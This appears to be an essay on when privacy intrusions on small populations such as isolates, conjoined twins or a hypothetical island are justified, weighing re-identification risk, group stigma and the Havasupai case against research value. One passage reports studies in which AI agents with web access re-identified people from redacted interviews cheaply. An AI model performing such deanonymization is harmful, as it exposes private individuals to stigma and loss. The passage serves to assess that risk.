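# When a Privacy Intrusion on a Small Population Is Justified by Benefits to Everyone: Estimating and Weighing Harm and Knowledge

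## Why small populations are studied and what makes the choice hard

In research ethics, a small population is a group that is small enough for a few facts to identify a member and whose name becomes associated with whatever researchers find. Examples include the people of one island, a religious community that marries within itself, a few families with a rare gene, and a single pair of unusual twins. Geneticists, physicians and neuroscientists seek out such groups because some questions are far easier to answer there than in a large, mixed population, and a few can't be answered anywhere else. The members of the group give up some privacy, while most of the people who stand to benefit live elsewhere.

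The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* treats medical research as one case of a wider problem in moral theory, which is when it is acceptable to expose some people to risk for the possible benefit of others. According to the entry, people become more uneasy as the distance between the risk and the benefit grows. Almost nobody objects when a healthy adult gives a kidney to a sibling, but more people hesitate when the kidney goes to a stranger. In research the benefit is more distant still, because the results may reach patients only if later studies succeed, a regulator approves the treatment, a company makes it and the patients can pay. When the population is small, the risk also reaches members of the group who never volunteered.

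### What a small group offers

A population isolate is a community that descends from a small number of founders and has stayed apart from its neighbours, through geography or custom, for many generations. *Using population isolates in genetic association studies* (Hatzikotoulas, Gilly and Zeggini, 2014) explains why this history is useful for research. Members resemble one another genetically because they inherited from the same few people. They also tend to have similar diets, habits and exposure to infections, which makes the effect of a gene easier to detect. Some isolates also have good records of ancestry. The Amish, Mennonites and Hutterites of North America keep extensive genealogies and live in large families under notably uniform conditions, according to *Founder Effects in Hereditary Hemorrhagic Telangiectasia*.

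The largest advantage comes from chance. If one of a few founders carried a rare genetic variant, the variant starts out common in the new community, and its frequency can rise further by chance over the generations, a process called genetic drift. One such variant disables the gene *APOC3* and is associated with low levels of certain blood fats. Researchers first found it among the Amish, and a later team confirmed the link in about 1,200 people from an isolated Greek population. The variant is 40 times rarer in the general European population, where Hatzikotoulas and colleagues report that a study would have needed 67,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. Most of that difference is due to the variant's rarity, since it would take 48,000 people from the general population to include as many carriers as the 1,200 did.

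Newer surveys find the same pattern. In 2025, *Actionable genetic variants in 4,198 Scottish participants* reported ten medically important variants that had become more than 50 times as common in Orkney or Shetland. *Rare variants and founder effect in the Beauce region of Quebec* identified 43 rare disease-causing variants at raised frequencies among 317 people from one part of Quebec. The most common was found in one in 11 people, and 11 of the 43 were virtually absent from the comparison group in urban Quebec. Diseases can cluster too. *Cysteinyl Leukotrienes Pathway Genes, Atopic Asthma and Drug Response* reported that 36% of the islanders on Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, had asthma, while the rate elsewhere rarely exceeds 10%. *Rare PANK2 variants and pantothenate-kinase-associated neurodegeneration in the Dominican Republic* describes patients in one province who have the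 same mutation, which causes a degenerative brain disease, in both copies of a gene called *PANK2*. They may be one of the largest such groups in the world.

None of this guarantees a useful result. Drift is random, so an isolate loses some variants as it accumulates others. In Orkney and Shetland, for example, the variants that usually cause inherited high cholesterol are at least ten times rarer than elsewhere. Members of an isolate also share long stretches of DNA, which makes the relevant region easier to find but the responsible variant within it harder to identify. Some discoveries never recur outside the group. Hatzikotoulas and colleagues reply that even these can reveal how a disease works, which is a reasonable hope but offers less than a finding that applies directly to other populations.

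The smallest population of interest is a pair, such as Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in British Columbia in 2006 who are joined at the head. A band of tissue appears to link their brains at the thalamus, which relays most signals from the senses. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes a test their neurosurgeon ran when they were two. He covered Krista's eyes, glued electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. Krista's brain responded strongly in the region that assembles images, and the test also worked with the roles reversed. The surgeon did not publish the results, and some neuroscientists consider the method too imprecise to show which region responded.

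Studying the twins could teach us about more than their own case. In *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, the philosopher Tom Cochrane (2020) asks whether two people can have the same experience at once. He concludes that the twins most likely do share some experiences, but concedes that their behaviour also fits two separate minds that receive the same signals. The twins report that they talk to each other in their heads, and he suggests a simple test of this in which they silently agree on a number between one and a thousand, then say it aloud together. The scientific literature records no other pair with this anatomy. Yet as of 2020, Cochrane found no thorough first-hand scientific report on them and had to rely on documentaries and newspaper articles. Dominus attributed the lack of investigation to the girls' age and the difficulty of scanning two joined heads. Their step-grandfather accepted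 whatever tests the girls' health required, but refused to let anyone "poke and prod and experiment on them".

### Why the same features weaken privacy

The features that attract researchers to these groups also make their members easy to recognise. Most of the ten variants in Orkney and Shetland trace back to a particular parish or isle at least two centuries ago. This helps doctors decide whom to test. But neighbours who know where a person's grandparents were born, or strangers who look it up, can also infer something about that person's risk of disease.

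Family trees have a similar double effect. A parent with two copies of a variant passes one to every child, so the parent's result reveals that the children carry it, whether or not they joined the study. For other relatives, the result gives only a probability, which can be worked out from the tree.

In a population of 300 people spread over 80 birth years and two sexes, fewer than two people on average share the same birth year and sex. A medical record that includes both therefore comes close to identifying its owner, even without a name. Linking such a record back to a person is called re-identification. *An evaluation of the ethical- regulatory practices for genomic data sharing* reports that respondents at three Ugandan research institutions worried that genomic data shared with demographic details are easier to trace. They also worried that a result contradicting someone's family or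 community identity could bring shame, rejection or the breakdown of a family. These interviews show what participants care about but provide little evidence of how often such harms occur.

Removing the Hogan twins' names from a study would not conceal their identity, since any accurate description identifies them. But refusing a study does not by itself keep people private. Dominus spent five days with the twins' family and told readers about the household's finances and the parents' relationship, and a television channel had already broadcast a documentary. Anyone judging a study of such people has to compare it with the exposure they already have.

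### Intrusion, social value and group harm

A privacy intrusion is the collecting, linking, inferring or publishing of information about people beyond what they have agreed to or could expect. Inferring counts because a researcher can learn about someone without using that person's records. Expectations matter because a patient may properly tell a doctor something that the doctor may not properly tell an employer. Ethicists use the term contextual integrity for the idea that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the setting, the people concerned and the kind of information. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* uses this idea to explain why informed consent matters for sharing data from UK Biobank, a large volunteer database, and reaches a different conclusion about particular genetic studies of Indigenous populations.

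A person may never notice any harm from an intrusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has built her life around stopping human cloning and whose stored sample helps researchers improve cloning. If the researchers have wronged her even though she never finds out, an estimate that counts only felt consequences will miss that wrong.

Social value is the good that a study's findings may do for people other than its participants. Van Delden and van der Graaf, in *Social Value*, tie it to the well-being of patients and society, and exclude scientists' careers and participants' sense of fulfilment. They draw on the 2016 guidelines that the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences prepared with the World Health Organization. Under those guidelines, the importance of information depends, among other things, on how serious the health need is, how new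 and promising the approach is, and how good the other ways of addressing the problem are. With a small population, it also matters whether the same knowledge is available elsewhere. Studying 1,200 people in an isolated population has less advantage if suitable data on 67,000 people from another population already exist.

Group harm is harm to people because they belong to the group studied, whether or not they took part, or harm to the group as an organised body. Hausman (2007) distinguishes the two in *Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research*. Individuals are harmed as members if, for example, insurers charge everyone from a certain valley more. A finding that weakens a tribal council's position in a land dispute harms an organised body with interests of its own, and adding up the losses to individual members does not fully capture that harm.

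Neither kind requires re-identifying anyone. Experts interviewed for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* pointed to findings on intelligence or criminality that feed a stereotype about a whole population even though every participant stays anonymous. *Perspectives regarding privacy in clinical research among research professionals* reports a focus group of research professionals from the Arab region in which one member asked whether a village can have privacy concerns of its own. Another gave the example of publishing that an area has four times the national rate of HIV. *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (2025) argues that such harms can be significant, particularly where studies combine genomic data with machine learning.

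### An invented island

In an invented example, an island has 300 people, and 90 of them (30 per cent) have a disease that affects 300 million people worldwide. Researchers want the islanders' medical records, family trees and genomes because they hope to find a cause that would take far longer to find elsewhere. Of the islanders, 240 agree and 60 refuse.

The researchers take no blood from the 60 people who refused and open none of their records, but they still learn a good deal about them because the refusers' parents, children and cousins are among the 240 who took part. Leaving a refuser out of the family tree gives that person only limited protection. If the tree includes a grandmother and her grandson but omits the parent between them, the parent's position is still known, and the two relatives' genomes narrow down what the parent's genome could contain.

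Publication also exposes islanders to inferences about their health. Worldwide, just under 4% of people have the disease. An employer who reads the island's figure and learns that an applicant comes from there can raise their estimate of the chance that the applicant has it to 30%, without access to any record.

So neither the agreement of 240 people nor the refusal of 60 settles the matter. If a single refusal could stop the study, one reluctant relative could prevent 240 people from using their own data to study a disease that many of them have.

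### The conflict

A utilitarian counts everyone's gains and losses equally and prefers the action with the best total. The island has one resident for every million patients. If the study eventually gave each of the 300 million patients one extra hour of good health, the total gain would be about 34,000 years, or 114 years for each islander. If that gain were certain, it is hard to think of a loss of privacy that would outweigh it. But it is not certain, and a utilitarian could easily reject a study with poor prospects, or one whose answer another team will soon find without studying the island.

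A rights theorist starts with the 60 people who refused, and holds that it is wrong to do certain things to a few people even for the good of many. Each refuser loses control over facts about their own body, while no single patient would lose more than an hour if the study stopped. Rights theorists disagree about whether small gains to many people can be added together and weighed against such a loss, and whether a large enough benefit would override the right. Under the 2016 guidelines, scientific and social value is the justification for research on people, but it cannot legitimate mistreatment or injustice. The dispute is over whether inferring a refuser's risk from a cousin's genome is mistreatment.

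In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Hans Jonas made the classic objection to justifying the use of people in research by its benefit to society. *Sixth Meeting* (2002), a transcript of the US President's Council on Bioethics discussing the essay, quotes its central passage. Jonas wrote that the main trouble with experimenting on a person is "that we make him a thing", a mere token or sample, rather than that we use him as a means, since people serve as means to one another's ends all the time. He argued that even a conscripted soldier still acts and understands what he is doing, while an experimental subject may only have something done to him.

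Jonas also doubted that the benefit to society was of a kind that justifies demanding sacrifice. A society may demand great sacrifices to avert a disaster, but medical progress is closer to the promotion of a good, and a society can survive without it. Choosing subjects by utility would also lead recruiters to the people who are easiest to get, such as captives and dependants. Jonas wanted the reverse order. He thought a signed consent form was not enough, and that recruitment should begin with scientists themselves because they best understand the purpose of an experiment and can make it their own.

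Janet Rowley, a member of the Council, objected that this picture leaves out cancer patients who have exhausted the standard treatments and are eager to join trials to help themselves and later patients. Her colleague Alfonso Gómez-Lobo answered that Jonas did not count an untried therapy as experimentation once standard treatments had failed. Gilbert Meilaender added that "nobody is handier than the desperate man", so a patient's eagerness alone should not reassure a researcher.

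The objection applies only partly to the island. Jonas was writing about experiments on persons, and reading a record does nothing to anyone's body. His distinction between disaster and progress also looks weak to people who are sick, since the disease is already a disaster for many of the 300 million. But his word "sample" fits the islanders uncomfortably well, because they interest the researchers for their ancestry and are, in Meilaender's sense, handy. The 240 can at least adopt the study's purpose as their own, especially since the disease affects their island. The 60 are the hardest part of the case because they have declined to adopt that purpose and the study draws on them anyway.

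### The order of the judgement

Someone who must approve or reject the island study has several questions to answer, and the earlier answers feed the later ones.

1. How much harm is the study likely to do to the participants, to the refusers and to the island as a community?
2. How far can the researchers reduce the intrusion? This comes before any weighing, because no benefit justifies a harm that they could have avoided at little cost.
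3. What is the knowledge worth before anyone has it, counting only what the study adds to what others would learn anyway?
4. How well have people predicted the value of research in the past, and how much should that lower confidence in the estimate?
5. Do the expected benefits exceed the expected harms when a utilitarian adds them up?
6. If they do, do the rights of the 60, or of the island as a whole, still forbid the study?
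7. Who has the authority to decide, and under what rules?

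## Estimating the harm to the people studied

The expected harm of an event is its probability multiplied by its severity. If a leak has a 5% chance of making someone lose ten days of good health, the expected loss is half a day. Both numbers are hard to find for a privacy intrusion, but the probability is easier to think about in steps. The data have to reach someone who should not have them, that person has to try to work out whose records they are, and the attempt has to succeed. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance of exposure is 5%. Much of the disagreement about anonymous data comes from people looking at different steps.

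An estimate of harm should count only the risk that the study adds to the risks people already face. The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz, in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011), complains that critics of data sharing often measure the risk of a release against zero instead of against those existing risks. On a small island, where neighbours usually know who is ill, they may learn little from a leaked diagnosis, but they would learn a lot from a leaked genetic result that the patient had told nobody about.

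### How quickly anonymity runs out

Suppose the researchers on the invented island release a file without names that gives each person's sex, decade of birth and disease status. Two sexes, nine decades and two disease states make 36 combinations, so the 300 islanders average about eight per combination. A record that fits eight people doesn't identify any one of them. If the file also gives family size in six bands, there are 216 combinations and the average falls to 1.4 people.

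That average combines different risks for sick and healthy islanders. The 90 people with the disease are spread over 108 of the cells, and the 210 without it over the other 108. If people fell into these cells at random, about 39 of the 90 sick islanders would be alone in theirs (44%), compared with about 30 of the 210 healthy ones (14%). Sick islanders, who have the most to hide, are therefore about three times as likely to be alone in a cell. A neighbour who already knows that someone is ill can use that fact to find the right record, then read everything else in it, such as a second diagnosis or evidence that a child has a different father.

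Even in a large population, a few facts can identify most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. But an attacker has to look those facts up for a stranger. On the island, a rough age and a family size also single people out, and most residents know both from memory.

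### Demonstrated attacks and recorded injuries

Yakowitz argued that privacy scholars had greatly exaggerated the danger. As of 2011 she knew of no case in which anyone had improperly re-identified the people in a research dataset. Her best evidence was a test for the US health department. A team compared about 15,000 patient records, stripped of identifying details under the federal health privacy rule, with commercially available data and correctly matched two people, or 0.013%. She argued that real datasets contain so many errors that an attacker can rarely be confident of a match. A stolen or mislaid hospital file is also an easier source of medical secrets, because it typically includes names.

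She also regarded skill as a barrier. In one Illinois case, a newspaper asked for a table of cancer patients' postal codes, diagnosis dates and types of cancer in order to look for clusters. The state called Sweeney as a witness. Sweeney had used $2,000 of other datasets to put correct names to most of the entries for a rare childhood cancer. The Illinois Supreme Court was unconvinced because it thought Sweeney had relied on her knowledge and experience, and that an ordinary person with the same software could not have done it.

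The two matches in 15,000 are a poor guide to the risk on the island. The American records came from a huge population and had lost most of their geographical detail, whereas any description of the island study reveals where its subjects live. The risk also depends heavily on what an attacker already knows, as events at UK Biobank, the database of 500,000 volunteers, show. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a Guardian investigation published in March 2026. Researchers had accidentally put volunteers' data online dozens of times, and one file held hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's cooperation, a reporter found that person's diagnoses using a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

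UK Biobank replied that nobody could repeat this without specific matching information from another source. That requirement protects most of its volunteers, since few strangers know when they were born or what surgery they have had. It would protect the islanders much less, because neighbours in a community of 300 notice when someone leaves for a heart operation.

The following month, data on all 500,000 volunteers appeared for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank had supplied the data to three research institutions. A minister said the data could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*. Nature's *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026) reports that UK Biobank, Alibaba and the British and Chinese governments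 had the listings removed before anyone bought the data. In its June report, UK Biobank (2026) called the offer a serious breach of contract, but maintained that researchers receive no information that identifies people even indirectly. That is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's test, in which a birth month and an operation were enough to identify someone.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the listing to argue that checking researchers before they receive data is not enough, because the failure came later. The first part of the chain therefore depends on how many copies of the data exist and who looks after them, and the good character of the team that applied for the data is weak evidence of either.

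Language models have reduced the skill needed to identify people. Lermen and colleagues tested AI agents with web access on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and released. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agents correctly named nine, got two wrong and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand and could not fully verify them. The agents also correctly named 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News (67%) and misnamed 25. These users were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden, because they had once linked their accounts to their real identities, though the researchers removed those links for the test. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

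In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews in the Anthropic release and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They then had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, which let them check every answer. The best systems identified 47% to 48% of these people. Masking names and similar details gave little protection. In a sample of interviews where the systems had already identified the person, at least one system still did so in 85% after masking.

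These tests used conversations instead of medical files, and they involved people with a public record online, often a professional one. A search engine would find much less about an islander who has never published anything. But at four dollars a person, someone without Sweeney's expertise could try to identify all 300 islanders for $1,200, and the Illinois court's reasoning depended on such expertise being scarce. Genetic data may make identification easier still, since Fullerton and Lee (2011), in *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, point out that enough of it can identify a person without any other details.

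None of these results shows that anyone was harmed. The reporter had the volunteer's permission, the researchers were running tests, and the listings came down before a sale. Yakowitz knew of only one re-identification done for any purpose other than demonstrating the risk, in which journalists matched doctors with long malpractice histories to an anonymous register of disciplinary actions. Later evidence has seriously weakened her claim that re-identification is difficult, but has done less to weaken her claim that it rarely hurts anyone.

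But the lack of reports is stronger evidence about some injuries than about others. Fraud victims tend to notice that money is missing, while a job applicant rejected because of a leaked diagnosis, and not told why, doesn't know there is anything to report. Yakowitz answers that whistleblowers and investigators have exposed other hidden abuses of data, but nobody can count the abuses they missed.

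Meeder and Doerr (2025), in *Our Theater of Anonymity*, go much further than Yakowitz would accept. They describe a growing recognition that almost all data can be re-identified, and they consider the usual practice of judging risk by whether names are present a kind of performance. Their claim about re-identification is defensible as a statement of what is possible, but estimating harm also requires knowing how often re-identification succeeds. In these tests, the success rate ranged from 0.013% to 67%, depending on the data, the people and the attacker. Those rates apply only when someone has the data and tries to re-identify people in it.

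### Intrusions that nobody notices

If a researcher opens the medical record of one of the 60 refusers out of curiosity, tells nobody and soon forgets its contents, the refuser's life goes exactly as it would have otherwise. If harm means having a worse experience, the researcher has done none. If harm means a setback to someone's interests, the answer depends on whether people have an interest in controlling who reads about them, even when they never find out. Even if the refuser was not harmed in either sense, the researcher may still have wronged them, because wronging someone means failing to give them what they are owed, which need not leave them worse off. For example, someone who breaks a promise made to a dying friend has wronged the friend, whether or not the dead can be harmed.

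Specialists disagree about whether using people's samples or data in research they object to harms them. Several of the 60 experts interviewed for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* distinguished losing control over one's samples from losing privacy. One described the loss of control as a risk to autonomy, and the paper classes it as a dignitary harm. One ethicist thought that an objectionable use of someone's data might make that person symbolically complicit without harming them. Another interviewee said that everyone can see the harm when a car hits a cyclist, but that advocates still had to explain what damage unwanted research does.

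One problem with counting only felt harm is that researchers could lower the estimate of harm by concealing the study better. A defender of that approach can reply that the people studied may find out. If the islanders have a 20% chance of learning about a covert study ten years later, the estimate should include a fifth of the distress they would then feel. Reviewers should make this calculation, but it doesn't account for why most people would still object to what the researcher did even if it stayed perfectly secret.

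The cleanest approach is to include the chance of discovery in the estimate of harm and leave out the wrong of the intrusion itself. That wrong may be a reason to forbid the study regardless of the total, so a reviewer who also included it in the estimate would count the same objection twice.

### Harm to members and harm to organised groups

Losing their reputation can hurt the islanders even if every individual record stays secure. The island also has a council, which makes it an organised group in Hausman's sense, so a study can harm the group itself as well as its members. The world's left-handed people have no such organisation, although a finding about left-handedness could still hurt each of them.

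*Protecting Groups from Genetic Research* (2008) adds a distinction between harms that come from the process of research and harms that come from its results. Combining this with Hausman's distinction gives four places to look for harm on the island:

| | Islanders as individuals | The island as an organised body |
|---|---|---|
| From the process | Neighbours press the 60 refusers to change their minds, and families quarrel | Researchers recruit door to door without asking the council, which loses standing |
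| From the findings | Employers elsewhere assume that any applicant from the island is likely to be ill | A finding about ancestry weakens the council's claim to its fishing grounds |

The remedies differ as well. Researchers who talk to the council early can avoid undermining it and may learn which families are already on bad terms, but those conversations won't stop a distant employer from reading the published result. *Protecting Groups from Genetic Research* therefore argues that consulting a community is justified for some kinds of harm but not for others, and warns that consultation may also do harm. It could, for instance, strengthen one faction on the island at the expense of another. Whether the council should be able to veto the study is a separate question about authority.

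Yakowitz does not count inferences about groups as breaches of privacy. She agrees with US statistical agencies that statistics are meant to reveal relationships, and that the agencies could publish very little if every inference counted as a disclosure. She also argues that group figures are a poor guide to individuals, and that data can discredit a stereotype as well as reinforce one. She cites a study by Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt that found no difference in cognitive skills between black and white babies at nine months old.

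These are good reasons not to ban such findings, but they don't justify leaving the harm out of an estimate. An employer who assumes that islanders have the disease is wrong about 210 of the 300, and that mistake is what harms those 210. The researchers also can't easily hide the island's unusual rate of disease, which causes the trouble, because it is why they came. How much such a finding harms a group depends on what outsiders already think of the group, a point that the philosopher Philip Kitcher has developed for groups that face prejudice.

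Fullerton and Lee examined how researchers used samples labelled with the donor's group but not the donor's name. The Human Genome Diversity Panel contains cells from 1,050 people in 51 populations, labelled only with the donor's sex, population and place of sampling. Researchers could obtain them by agreeing to terms by email, with no formal review of their plans. Fullerton and Lee found 148 papers from 2002 to 2009 that used the samples or data from them, and judged that most fitted the collection's original purpose. A minority reported results that people could find stigmatising, such as differences between populations in genes that other studies had linked to schizophrenia, nicotine addiction or brain size.

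Fullerton and Lee gave five examples instead of a count because they accepted that such judgements are subjective. They also thought it unlikely that any of the five papers had directly affected the donors. Their review is therefore good evidence that samples end up in research donors might reject, but weak evidence about how much anyone suffers as a result.

### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai are a Native American people who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of type 2 diabetes. Around 1990, members of the tribe took their concern about the disease to John Martin, a professor at Arizona State University whom they trusted. Martin worked on the project with another professor, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study mental illness, though Martin doubted the tribe would be interested.

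Fullerton and Lee report that 200 members of the tribe gave blood for the project in 1989. According to other accounts, 400 people gave samples between 1990 and 1994. The consent form was broad. Many who signed it had not finished high school and spoke English as a second language, and they understood the research to be about diabetes.

The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for, but scientists at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and human migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, discovered this in 2003. The tribe issued a banishment order that May and sued the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the university, in 2004.

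The tribe's complaints included invasion of privacy, emotional distress, negligence, violation of civil rights and the absence of informed consent. Several of these make sense only given Havasupai beliefs. Members hold that the dead cannot rest while any part of the body remains unburied, so keeping blood in a freezer was a serious matter however it was used. They don't discuss inbreeding or mental illness even among themselves, and much of the later research conflicted with beliefs inherited from their ancestors. Tilousi said they would never have agreed to that research. The university's side argued that the claims came too late and that the tribe had not supported them with facts showing emotional or physical harm. Markow maintained that she had been doing good research.

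The regents settled in 2010, agreeing to pay $700,000, return the blood, help build a health clinic on the reservation and provide scholarships. As a result, no court decided whether the researchers were entitled to use the samples as they did, and the case set no legal precedent.

The tribe could show harm without showing that a stranger had re-identified a donor. The tribe suffered distress, and some members became afraid to seek medical care in case doctors used their blood for more research. That fear can damage people's health long after a study ends. Other tribes reacted by prohibiting research altogether, which may delay treatments that their own members need. An estimate based only on the chance of a leak would have been close to zero and missed these harms. Fullerton and Lee note that the US guidance in force when they wrote required no research review for passing on samples without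 names.

The settlement is a poor measure of the harm. Divided among 200 donors, $700,000 would be $3,500 each, but a settlement reflects what each side expects to gain or lose in court, and the tribe cared more about getting the blood back than about the money. The case is more useful for identifying where harm can come from. The tribe had asked for the diabetes study, and the damage came from what researchers did with the samples afterwards. For the island, reviewers should therefore estimate the harm from everything the stored data would allow, including studies that nobody has yet proposed.

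### What reviewers count and what communities fear

In the United States, the ethics boards that review research on people follow regulations known as the Common Rule. According to Meeder and Doerr, boards apply it unevenly, weighing a study's benefits to individuals and society against its risks to individuals alone. A board reviewing the island study this way would count the hoped-for benefits to 300 million patients but ignore any damage to the island's reputation.

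*Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* proposes that boards and researchers consider group harm systematically, and that researchers tell participants about it when asking for consent. It also calls for regulators to reconsider when boards may allow research without consent. Warning participants would help the 240 islanders who agreed to make a better decision, but it would not help the 60 who refused, because the harm to the island's reputation would affect them too.

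Ignoring the group can also make reviewers too cautious. Meeder and Doerr point out that many people in rare-disease communities think research is worth the privacy risks of open data, so a board may protect them from risks they would gladly accept. On an island where 30% of people have the disease, many residents might feel the same way.

The interview studies largely asked professionals, so they offer little direct evidence of what such communities fear most. In *Thought leader perspectives*, more than three-quarters of the experts raised harm to dignity or to groups, and about 60% of those did so without prompting. They were discussing a hypothetical study of a million Americans. One ethicist said that community risks probably wouldn't arise in a study that recruited people of all backgrounds, but might in a study of only one community. Another expert feared that if a drug worked poorly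 for many members of an ethnic group, doctors might also withhold it from members it would have helped.

*An evaluation of the ethical- regulatory practices for genomic data sharing* interviewed Ugandan researchers, lawyers, ethics committee members and regulators. It also reviewed eight data-sharing agreements, none of which specified how the community would share in the benefits. A community could therefore accept the risks, learn that others have profited, and feel exploited even if no data leaked. Professionals may well be right about such fears, but we can't estimate a probability from their interviews. Also, only seven of the 60 experts who discussed the imaginary American study specialised in historically disadvantaged populations.

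### An estimate for the island

Comparing harms with each other, and later with benefits, requires a common unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. A person who spends a year at 90% of full health loses 0.1 QALY, or about 36 days of full health.

Suppose each islander has a 5% chance of being personally exposed, and would then lose 0.1 QALY to anxiety, strained relationships or lost opportunities. Suppose each also has a 10% chance of suffering from stigma attached to the island, and would then lose 0.2 QALY, because stigma lasts longer and is harder to escape.

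- Exposure: 300 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.5 QALYs
- Stigma: 300 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 6 QALYs
- Total: 7.5 QALYs, or about nine healthy days per islander

Stigma accounts for four-fifths of the total, and a board that considered only risks to individuals from exposure would miss it.

The population of 300 is given, but the other four inputs are guesses. The evidence on re-identification leaves a wide range for the chance of exposure. If the researchers' file were certain to leak and someone were certain to attack it, the success rates in the tests above would imply a loss of anywhere from 0.004 QALYs (at 0.013%) to 20 QALYs (at 67%). There is even less evidence for the chance of stigma, because no study described here followed a community to see how often a published finding hurt its members. If stigma were certain, the loss would be 60 QALYs. The severity estimates have the least support. They are meant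 to be plausible for an average islander, and could be far too low for someone who loses a job or a marriage.

The calculation also applies the same 5% to the 60 refusers, whose own records are not in the file. Their relatives' genomes expose them too, but probably less. Leaving them out of the first line would reduce it only from 1.5 to 1.2 QALYs, so this guess matters much less than the ones about stigma.

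An expected total can be misleading about what is likely to happen. A leaked file would probably expose many islanders together, and a headline about the island would affect all of them. In the extreme case, where each event harms everyone or no one and the two are independent, there is roughly an 85% chance that the islanders lose nothing and a 10% chance that they lose at least 60 QALYs between them to stigma. The expected loss is still 7.5 QALYs, but a community might reasonably worry more about the 10% chance of a large loss than that average suggests.

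With better evidence, the estimate could include some of the harms it now omits. Islanders might avoid doctors, as some Havasupai did, or have unnecessary surgery because of a misread genetic result. Children born after the study would inherit the island's reputation. Other losses can't be measured in QALYs. If the council loses its fishing grounds, islanders may be poorer, but QALYs don't measure the council's loss of authority. They also don't count the intrusion on someone who refused to take part but whose record is read in secret, because that person loses no healthy days.

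## Reducing the intrusion before weighing it

Suppose the researchers can answer their question with each islander's decade of birth. Exact birth dates would then make every islander easier to identify without adding to the benefit for the 300 million patients, so even a very valuable study wouldn't justify collecting them. Under the necessity test, the benefits of research can't justify an intrusion that the researchers could have avoided without much loss to the science.

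Reviewers have to apply the test to each part of a study. If they ask only whether the whole study does more good than harm, they will approve pointless intrusions whenever the expected benefit is large enough to outweigh them.

Occasionally the less intrusive method also gives better results. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, describe a case from US business statistics. The Census Bureau obscured some details of its business figures before publishing them, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis used the published figures to build the national accounts. If the Bureau of Economic Analysis had used the confidential originals and protected only the finished accounts, the accounts would have been more accurate and the businesses would have had more privacy. The law already allowed the agencies to share the data,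 so the existing practice failed the necessity test.

Usually, though, protecting privacy hinders the research somewhat, and how much hindrance counts as "little" is a matter of judgement. A week's delay is minor, while halving the chance of finding the gene is a substantial loss. For anything in between, reviewers have to compare how much a measure reduces the intrusion with how much it hinders the research, which is a small version of the weighing that comes later.

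### Collecting and releasing less

The researchers could study the disease in a larger population elsewhere, where each person is harder to pick out and no single community gets a reputation for being ill. But that study might need dozens of times as many people, as with the *APOC3* variant, and each would face some risk too. The test rules out studying the island only if suitable data from elsewhere already exist or would be cheap to collect.

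Dropping variables often does less damage to the research. In the file described earlier, leaving out family size would cut the expected number of sick islanders who are alone in their cell from about 39 to below one. The researchers can keep family size in their own copy and leave it out of the one they share. The family tree is harder to give up, because they use it to check whether a variant and the disease pass down the generations together.

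Leaving the island's name out of the published paper is meant to reduce stigma, which most of the other measures do little to prevent. It works badly when readers can identify the island from the finding. Few islands have 300 people and a disease rate of 30%, and the researchers' earlier publications may narrow the choice further. Secrecy would also hurt some islanders, because a mainland doctor treating them would not know to test for the variant.

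One compromise is to publish the variant and how it causes disease, but not the island's disease rate. A laboratory looking for a drug needs the biology but has little use for the rate. Reviewers who want to check the evidence could see the full figures in confidence.

Another option is to delay releasing the results. The Census Bureau releases the complete responses to each US census after 72 years, which Abowd and Schmutte interpret as an implicit admission that the harm from lost privacy changes over time relative to the benefits of access. Genetic information loses its sensitivity more slowly because grandchildren carry the same variants. Most of today's patients would also die before a 72-year embargo ended. A delay of a few months would harm patients much less and would give the island's council time to prepare for news coverage. Withholding the results permanently would be worse than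 not doing the study, since the islanders would have given up their privacy without anyone benefiting.

### Controlling who sees the data

Controlled access keeps the detail but limits who can use it and for what. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* treats the terms on which information is shared as one factor in whether sharing it is acceptable. Access rules change those terms and who receives the information. An employer and a geneticist could read the same file about the island, but the islanders accepted only the geneticist's reason for reading it. Enforceable limits on later uses would also have addressed the main complaint in the Havasupai case, that old samples were used for new research.

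In the strictest version, the data never leave the custodian. Statistical agencies run research data centers where outside researchers analyse confidential records, and staff check the results before anyone takes them away. This arrangement would have made the UK Biobank listing much less likely, because the recipients would have had no complete copy to pass on.

Abowd and Schmutte suggest something similar for US tax returns. The tax authority used to protect its public file by averaging small sets of returns, usually three at a time. This blurred the exact relationship between income and tax that economists need to simulate a new tax law. The authority could instead run the simulations itself on the real returns and release protected results. For the island, a custodian could run a geneticist's program and send back only the answer. However, someone has to pay for the staff and computers,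 and the arrangement works best for analyses the custodian can anticipate.

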